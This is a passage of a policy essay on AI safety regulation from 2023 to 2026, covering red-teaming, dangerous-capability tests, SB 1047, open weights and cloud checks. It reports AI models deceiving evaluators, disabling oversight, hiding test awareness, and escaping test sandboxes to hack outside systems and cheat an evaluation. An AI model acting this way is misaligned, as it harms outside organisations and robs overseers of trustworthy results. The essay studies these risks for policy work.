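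All six exercises found risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers may have fixed the problems before launch, or launched despite them. The public record seldom shows which, because companies had no standard way to report what they fixed or whether the fixes worked. Only three of the six exercises produced public examples of bad behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. Feffer and colleagues also observe that staff have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to recommend stopping a release, while outsiders lack the power to stop it.

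Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with outputs whose danger people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with clearer problems, such as leaks of private data. The order's reporting list consisted of weapons, hacking and loss of control, so much of the published experience was with other risks. The practice was so unsettled that even firms with experience of red-teaming asked NIST for concrete guidance.

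Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them. They still see a use for red-teaming, and recommend that testers report the resources they used, how they judged success, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests the model went through. Their sample covers only what was public by early 2024, and companies may do more in private, but regulators who rely on published reports have the same limited view.

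### What a clean result proves

Red-teaming that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of succeeding. The probability that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 failures, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if a million users made one attempt each, about 3,000 would succeed.

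That calculation makes the testing look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that later attackers will try the same sorts of things. Real attackers adapt when an attempt fails, and one person who finds a method can pass it on to thousands. A model may also be given new tools or more training after the test.

Later competitions show how much persistence matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest against 22 AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as moving money or opening files. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and a little over 60,000 succeeded, about one in 30. If each attempt had an independent one-in-30 chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 29% of the time, and 100 attempts 97% of the time. When the researchers reused the strongest attacks,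 nearly all the models they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

Being larger or more capable did little to protect models in that contest. This qualifies Anthropic's 2022 finding that larger models trained on human feedback resisted attack better. The attackers in 2025 had better methods, and the agents had more ways to do harm.

A test can also miss a flaw because of the language the testers use. In a challenge organised by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, testers working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to make a model reveal protected information. In Khmer, the model revealed it at once in response to a simple question, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). A tester working only in English in a 50-minute session, like those at DEF CON, would probably have reported that the model protected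 the information.

### The case for red-teaming

Defenders of red-teaming can accept all of this, since its purpose is to find problems while the developer can still fix them. Security experts never meant it as a certificate. Feffer and colleagues cite an older account by Wood and Duggan, who insist that red-teaming "is not an audit" and warn that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they find.

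Red-teaming has a good record of exposing harmful behaviour. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, it found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Anthropic used its crowdworkers' choices to train the models that became harder to attack. Outside researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and told OpenAI, which made the attack less likely to work, but only after the researchers published their findings 90 days later. Feffer and colleagues call that response a rare exception, and found that most of the flaws in their survey persisted after researchers reported them.

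The defence works for engineers, but less well for officials who treated red-teaming as a source of assurance. The executive order directed NIST to write procedures for red-team tests "to enable deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy systems". A list of the flaws one team happened to find can help with that, but an official can't conclude from it that a model is safe enough to release.

Wood and Duggan's warning also points to a problem with any legal duty to red-team. A company that can be fined for a bad result has a reason to test gently, but without the threat of a fine it has less reason to fix what it finds. Ganguli and colleagues noted that most organisations have strong incentives not to share their findings. A regulator can reduce the problem by keeping reports confidential, as the AI Act does, but then customers and independent researchers learn nothing from them.

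### Red-teaming in the latest rules

The American reporting duty ended in January 2025, when Trump rescinded the executive order, but NIST's glossary still defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in almost the same words as the order's first sentence on the subject.

Newer rules mostly treat red-teaming as part of evaluation. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 lists it as one method of evaluating a model, alongside benchmarks, practical tasks and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. California's SB 53 centers on a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk. The federal testing scheme of June 2026 measures hacking ability, which makes it a dangerous-capability evaluation. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, which Wood and Duggan said is different from red-teaming.

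The change makes sense because officials can use a repeatable evaluation to compare two models, or one model with a threshold, which they can't do with a list of flaws. But a developer who runs only prepared tests will find only the problems that somebody thought to prepare for, and the six exercises of 2022 and 2023 suggest that open-ended attacks find others. The code of practice allows both prepared tests and open-ended attacks.

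Texas's AI statute, in effect since January 2026, instead gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through red-team testing. This suits what red-teaming can do, because a company benefits from finding a flaw but gets no credit for a clean result. The statute also protects companies that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile. NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance under Biden's order, and it has legal weight in Texas even though the order is no longer in force.

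## Dangerous-capability evaluations, 2023 to 2026: what the tests can show

Officials turned to dangerous-capability evaluations because their results are easier to compare than a red team's findings. In a typical evaluation, the model attempts a task such as taking over a company's network, and the testers record how far it gets.

### The 2023 proposal

The method took shape in May 2023, the month Altman testified. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how tightly to guard it. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Seven of the 21 also helped write the July white paper on frontier AI regulation.

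"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper, deals with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine abilities to test for: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes telling whether the model is in training, under evaluation or in use. Self-proliferation means escaping from the developer's computers, earning money and running copies elsewhere.

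Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test both what a model can do and whether it tends to do harm of its own accord. They expected the second to be harder to test, because good behaviour in a few settings is little evidence of good behaviour in others. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. The rule suits regulators because they don't have to guess anyone's intentions, but it works only if the test resembles real-world conditions.

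The tests would start before a large training run, on smaller models that might give early warning, and continue at intervals during the run. If the results were bad enough, the developer would pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, both the developer's staff and outside researchers and auditors would test the model. The developer would then release it gradually and test it again after major updates. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators could set a minimum period for testing before release and require outside audits.

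They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Models can have abilities nobody has found. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Developers might train models to pass, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions tests, and officials might put too much faith in the results. Testing could also cause harm, since a badly run test of whether a model can spread itself might let it spread.

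### Public testers

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI made its tests harder to keep up with improving models. Staff first questioned models in chat, then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden text, and later built simulated attacks with many steps. Two years before that evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

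The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced that frontier developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before deployment (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The same paper relays a doubt about whether CAISI has enough staff and money, since developers had recently released six models in three months. In July NIST launched a platform that grades models on private data, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risk and the first from its partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

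The EU's AI Act has required developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them since August 2025, but it leaves most of the testing to the developers.

*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, cites tests of Google's Gemini models in five risk areas and a study in which 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. It also criticizes this work for testing isolated abilities in scenarios the researchers had designed. A model that can copy itself onto a laboratory computer might not last long on machines whose owners are trying to remove it.

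### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how the method works in practice.

Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. In one, the attacker already has access to a company's network and directs an AI model to take it over. AISI turned this threat model into "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over fully. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker must combine many skills and keep track of the whole attack.

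To elicit Mythos Preview's capabilities, AISI gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI could compare the results with earlier models' scores and with an estimate that human experts would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of the ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But one success shows that the model can do it, and an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

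AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks. The test may understate the model's skill, because scores were still rising when the model reached its token limit. It may also make attacks look too easy, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

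The last step is a decision, which Anthropic had already made when it announced the model. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. No law required it to ask a regulator. In response to its own results, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs.

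### Was the restriction justified?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence and distinguishes discovery, which is finding a weakness in a program, from exploitation, which is writing code that uses a known weakness to break into the program or crash it.

There is good evidence of a real jump in exploitation capability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

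The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

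Epoch AI still thinks wide access to such a model would force companies to fix flaws much faster or suffer more successful attacks. The exploitation evidence alone made Anthropic's caution reasonable.

### Scores that depend on the tester

The argument over Mythos Preview was partly about measurement. People who judged it no better than GPT-5.5 often relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Some also used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

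The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym asks models to exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI took 65% as the maximum, which makes a raw score of 60% about 92% of what is achievable. A law that applied only to models scoring at least 70% would probably never apply to any model.

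Evaluators also count successes differently. AISI reports how often a single attempt succeeds. On its own capture-the-flag test, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would score about 20% by AISI's method and 93% by OpenAI's. A legal threshold based on such scores therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts.

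Even a model that clearly fails a test may pass it later. In its first account, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. By June, according to Epoch AI, AISI reported that the April version had completed it in three of ten attempts. The difference may come from a stronger version of the model or from better testing. Either way, a regulator who relied on the first result would have been wrong within about two months.

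### A trial with 153 novices

Hacking tests run on computers, so they can come fairly close to the real activity. This is harder in biology, where somebody has to do the laboratory work. By 2025 the leading models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and companies and governments worried that the models could help amateurs make a virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that worry directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen some requests. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked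 alone in a well-equipped laboratory on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
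| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but this does not show that AI had no effect. Only nine people finished, and the data are consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the range of uncertainty around that estimate also included no effect.

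The models helped least with work that needed exact details. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues conclude there is a gap between benchmark scores and practical use. Their case is strong for unguided beginners using mid-2025 models. But the study doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same models, or what beginners could do with newer ones.

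Trials like this are slow. Hong and colleagues published theirs nearly eight months after it began, in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Such trials provide the most realistic evidence available, but a regulator can't learn much from them about a model due out in a few weeks.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model detects it and deliberately underperforms. *ANCHOR* cites 2025 research showing that frontier models can strategically deceive their evaluators and try to disable oversight.

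Testers can look for this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, where it sometimes remarks that the task looks like an evaluation. They call this verbalised evaluation awareness. It was reportedly falling when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, an idea that *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the model by thezvi, greeted with disbelief. Testers can't tell from the written reasoning alone whether the model suspected tests less often, which would be good news, or suspected them just as often but no longer wrote it down, which would be bad news.

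A model can also score higher because it recognises a test. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on the evaluation. A Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that testing could cause this kind of harm. The escapes were also better evidence of hacking ability than a score from a network without defenders.

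### What a score can justify in law

Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to build these tests into the rules for releasing AI, much as regulators rely on tests of drugs, airliners and cars. The usual objection is that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better elicitation might reveal more.

Low scores are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that could complete "The Last Ones" one time in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. Once testers have ruled out cheating, however, a completed run shows that the model can do the task in that setting, even if it scores lower in a later test. A law can therefore attach duties to a high score, but it shouldn't treat a low score as clearance to release the model.

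A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability without showing that it will cause harm. The novices had models that outscored experts on written tests, yet few of them finished the work. A developer who disputes a duty could fairly point out that a benchmark score doesn't prove that anyone is in danger. This objection matters more for heavier duties. A benchmark score is reason enough to ask a company for a few weeks' early access, which is a small burden. Before pulling a model off the market, officials ought to have evidence about what people actually do with it.

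Legal consequences also affect how companies test. A developer that takes on extra duties if its model scores above a threshold has a reason to test with few attempts and a small budget. A regulator that relies on the developer's figures needs to know the budget, the number of attempts and the model version, or must run the tests itself.

### The American order

The Trump administration chose a light duty and gave the testing to a government agency. The president was due to sign the order in late May 2026, with company leaders present, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned that morning. Some people in the industry feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies. Trump told reporters that he didn't want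 to endanger the American lead over China. His supporters were divided, and days earlier more than 60 of them had asked him to make testing mandatory.

He signed a revised order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

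Frazier and Rozenshtein consider even the draft very mild because participation was voluntary. They concede that a company that joins may ship later than one that doesn't, and that officials who help choose the trusted partners could favour some firms. But they argue that without an order, the government would still get access, through private channels and on terms that varied from case to case.

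The test covers only hacking. That suits a 30-day window, because testers can run simulated attacks by computer, unlike laboratory trials. But a model with alarming abilities in biology would not count as a "covered frontier model" unless it was also good at hacking.

The National Security Agency (NSA) keeps its benchmark classified, so developers can't easily train a model on it. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may also not know in advance whether their model will qualify, and that foreign companies may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent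 assessors, since they don't depend on the developers for money.

That criticism is persuasive because a hacking score depends heavily on the number of attempts, the budget and the difficulty of the test. If the NSA's benchmark became saturated, outsiders could not tell. The agency's deputy director also did not say in late August which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

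### The AI Office

The European Commission has more power and publishes more about how it uses that power. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require access to do so, order companies to correct their practices, and impose fines. These powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

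The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above the European compute threshold by mid-2025, or about one for each member of staff. A team of that size can examine a few models closely but has to take most developers' results on trust. Three campaign groups made this point in an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wrote that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results.

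The escapes that summer were the first test of these powers. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. It asked how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

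Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment, according to people familiar with its thinking cited in The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). If the exemption applies, the AI Office will have the least authority during pre-release testing, the stage at which Shevlane and colleagues most wanted the results to count. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

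## Licences, shutdown duties and cloud checks: proposals lawmakers turned down

Evaluations give regulators information, but the developer still decides whether to train and release a model. Several proposals since 2023 would have given officials a say in that decision, or at least let them know who was training which models. Lawmakers rejected most of these proposals, often for reasons that had little to do with whether they would work.

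### Licences for models

Licensing makes a company wait for official approval, while a reporting duty lets it go ahead unless somebody stops it. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues more cautiously suggested that governments could license the release of frontier models and "potentially" their development, but warned that a badly balanced regime could stifle innovation.

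Licensing models requires officials to judge before release whether a model is safe enough. Tests couldn't support that judgement in 2023 and still can't in 2026, because a low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Drug regulators can demand a clinical trial, but the closest equivalent for AI, the laboratory trial with 153 novices, was too slow to guide decisions about new models. A licensing office would have had to refuse almost every model or approve models on evidence it knew to be weak. It could instead have licensed companies based on their security, staff and testing programmes, much as aviation authorities approve manufacturers as well as aircraft. That approach is more practical, but it gives less assurance that a particular model is safe.

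Most opponents in 2023 made a different argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, commented on the July paper before publication. In an essay that month, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argued that development licences would work only if the state kept powerful models out of everyone else's hands, which would require surveillance of computing and leave the technology with a few companies and governments. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in June that falling training costs would make licences unenforceable, and that a market with fewer models would spread the same flaws through more products.

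The argument about costs has held up well for older abilities, which developers can now reproduce with a small fraction of the original compute. It is weaker against a licence that covers only the newest and largest models. The worry about entrenching big companies also depends on the threshold, and it becomes more serious as training gets cheaper. No start-up could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, so a licence at that level would have excluded almost no one who was not already excluded by the price.

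Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body in their September 2023 framework for an AI law, but Congress did not enact it. Neither Biden's order the following month nor Trump's order of June 2026 required licences. The idea failed in Washington because of politics and reasonable doubt about the tests. China did adopt something similar. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, in effect require companies to get official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. But Chinese reviewers mainly check the content of the answers, so China's experience is a poor guide to whether officials can judge catastrophic risk.

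### Restrictions on open weights

Biden's order also asked the Commerce Department what to do about models whose developers publish the weights. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards with some extra training. Both points were largely accepted, but people disagreed about how much harm would follow and what would be lost if governments restricted publication, since open models let small companies and academic researchers work without a large developer's permission.

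The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It based its answer on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. If an attacker could get just as far with a closed chatbot and a university library, open weights add no marginal risk, even if the open model's answers look alarming. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

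This was a decision to wait, and it refuted neither side. It also rested on a comparison between open and closed models that changes over time. When the safeguards on closed models are easy to get around, as red-teamers kept finding, publishing the weights of a similar model adds little risk. The added risk grows when closed developers control access more tightly. In April 2026 Anthropic could limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies because it had not published the weights. No one could have limited access to an open model with the same hacking ability, so its marginal risk would have been much larger than anything NTIA could measure in 2024.

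The novice trial had the right design for measuring marginal risk, but it used closed models. To learn how much risk open weights add, researchers would need a third group using an open model with its safeguards removed.

The politics changed faster than the evidence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly so that the world would build on American ones, and federal restrictions dropped off the agenda.

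### SB 1047

California's legislature went further than Washington and passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered versions of such models that another company had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. Wiener said these limits would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

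A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but the $100 million cost condition would have stayed in the statute, rising only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to models below that cost, however dangerous they turned out to be. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If rental prices fell as fast as chips have improved, the same money would buy about 4.7 × 10²⁶ three years later.

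Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect the weights against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable disasters.

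An early version of the bill was much stricter, asking developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability. Nobody could honestly say that about a model that didn't yet exist. According to a California State Assembly analysis, committee amendments then removed the "limited duty exemption", the bill's later name for the lighter treatment of models that passed a similar test. The final bill asked for reasonable care, the standard courts already apply to people who cause accidents.

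The legislature also limited which harms counted, excluding those caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere and those to which the model had not materially contributed. These exclusions resemble NTIA's concept of marginal risk, except that a court would have assessed the risk after a disaster, in lawsuits that the attorney general could have brought.

Under the shutdown duty, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of the model and every copy or modified version "controlled by a developer". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the duty would scare programmers away from open models, because someone might shut down the models they had built on. The final wording largely addresses this concern, because a developer does not control copies that other people have downloaded. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom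 vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also described the duty as covering only models that companies directly control.

Under the same wording, the duty could achieve little against stolen or published weights. Stopping a model on the developer's own servers is ordinary engineering, and the main technical difficulty is deciding when to do it. The bill would have required developers to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. A hasty shutdown might harm a hospital network that depended on the model.

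Open-source developers had a better objection to another part of the bill, which required the safety protocol to cover what other people might do to the model after release, including removing its safeguards. A company that publishes a model's weights knows that somebody will remove the safeguards. It would have had to show reasonable care about modifications it could neither see nor stop, while a company that kept its weights private could monitor its users and cut them off. The bill didn't ban open release, but it would probably have led lawyers to advise against it for very capable models.

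OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic had asked for changes and received many of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although the company still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous to us", according to West Hawaii Today. The two companies had similar knowledge of the technology but reached opposite conclusions, which suggests the dispute was largely about who should regulate and how much legal risk was tolerable.

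### The veto and the small-model claim

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could create "a false sense of security". He argued, without giving a study or example, that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

Newsom was right that a small model can have a dangerous ability and that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss it. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who had a narrow drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. Biological models also need far less compute than chatbots.

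Such models may not be as dangerous overall as general-purpose ones. Someone with a list of molecules still has to make the compound, keep it stable and spread it, and the novice trial suggests that this kind of practical work stops many people who have good written advice. A general-purpose model can help with many of these steps, and can also write code or use other tools, including specialised models. The most alarming ability to appear in the two years after the veto was the skill at breaking into networks shown by Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from one of the largest developers.

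Cheaper training also supports Newsom's position, because small models catch up with the large models of a few years earlier, and reasoning training has sped this up. But large models are still the best place to look for early warning. A regulator who examines them first may learn about a dangerous ability before it spreads to small models, even if most of the harm may eventually happen there.

Even if the claim were entirely true, it would be a poor reason for a veto, because lawmakers could have passed both SB 1047 and a separate rule for specialised chemical and biological models. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left narrow models out of their proposal. They reasoned that somebody who builds a model to find poisons intends the harm or can foresee it, so targeted laws suit the case better, and they urged legislators to fill any gaps in those laws quickly.

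Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. IBM had made the same argument in 2023, and France, Germany and Italy took it up later that year. The commentator thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use come too late, because once a dangerous system exists nobody can reliably enforce them on its users or on the system itself. This reply is strongest for catastrophic misuse, since terrorists will not register as high-risk users, and much weaker for hiring or lending software, where the harm comes from companies that regulators can identify and fine.

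The message's two complaints would also require opposite changes, since the bill would have to be extended to cover small models and cut back to exclude harmless uses. Newsom asked for neither change specifically. He called for rules that rested on "empirical evidence and science" and asked Li and two other academics to lead a study. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, took a wider view of evidence than the veto seemed to, counting modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as harms that had already happened. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

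In his veto message, Newsom didn't mention the shutdown duty or dispute the idea of legal liability. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that bad actors should face severe consequences. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations but has no shutdown duty, so the size of the covered models seems unlikely to have been his deciding objection. Large companies and investors had lobbied against the vetoed bill, and Newsom began his argument by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California.

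### Checks on cloud customers

SB 1047 also contained a duty for cloud companies. Anyone running a computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second would have had to find out whether a customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so. California State Assembly staff described this as a "know your customer" requirement that included the ability to shut down the computers in use. The term comes from bank rules that require checking who clients are and watching for suspicious transactions.

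*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had worked out a federal version of the cloud checks, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. Most developers rent their chips, and cloud providers already count chip-hours for billing. A provider can convert those hours into an approximate number of operations without looking at the customer's data or model. Above a threshold that officials would revise regularly, the provider would verify the customer's identity, keep records and report customers who matched a government profile of high risk. The government could then order the provider to cut off some of them.

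Egan and Heim's main argument concerned China. American export rules restricted the sale of advanced chips, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet. A bill in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this. Egan and Heim preferred checks, because a ban would send American companies' Chinese customers to other suppliers. Rented computing is also easier to control than hardware, because a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas an exported chip stays abroad.

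The second purpose of the checks was safety. Officials would learn who was training the largest models, and the checks could help confirm that companies kept their voluntary commitments. Egan and Heim also foresaw that a model might rent computers to run copies of itself, and they wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity.

The scheme has technical weaknesses. A developer could divide 10²⁶ operations equally among ten providers, and each would see only 10²⁵ unless they shared information. Dividing a single training run this way is difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly, but later work on synthetic data or reinforcement learning is easy to divide. A company that owns its data centres has no provider to check it, although Egan and Heim suggested that the rules might extend to in-house computing. Their proposal also leaves out inference compute,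 which has become a large omission since reasoning models arrived. The checks would still catch careless evaders, as they do in banking, though not careful ones.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with hacking. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing it, and Trump's rescission of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to require the reports on AI training. California's proposed duty, which would have covered domestic customers too, had already failed with SB 1047. Neither outcome followed an official finding that the checks couldn't work.

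The China problem did lead to a rule. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes much of the gap that Egan and Heim described, but it works by controlling chips and is aimed at a foreign rival. It gives officials no general view of who is training frontier models in the United States.

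### Licences for evaluators

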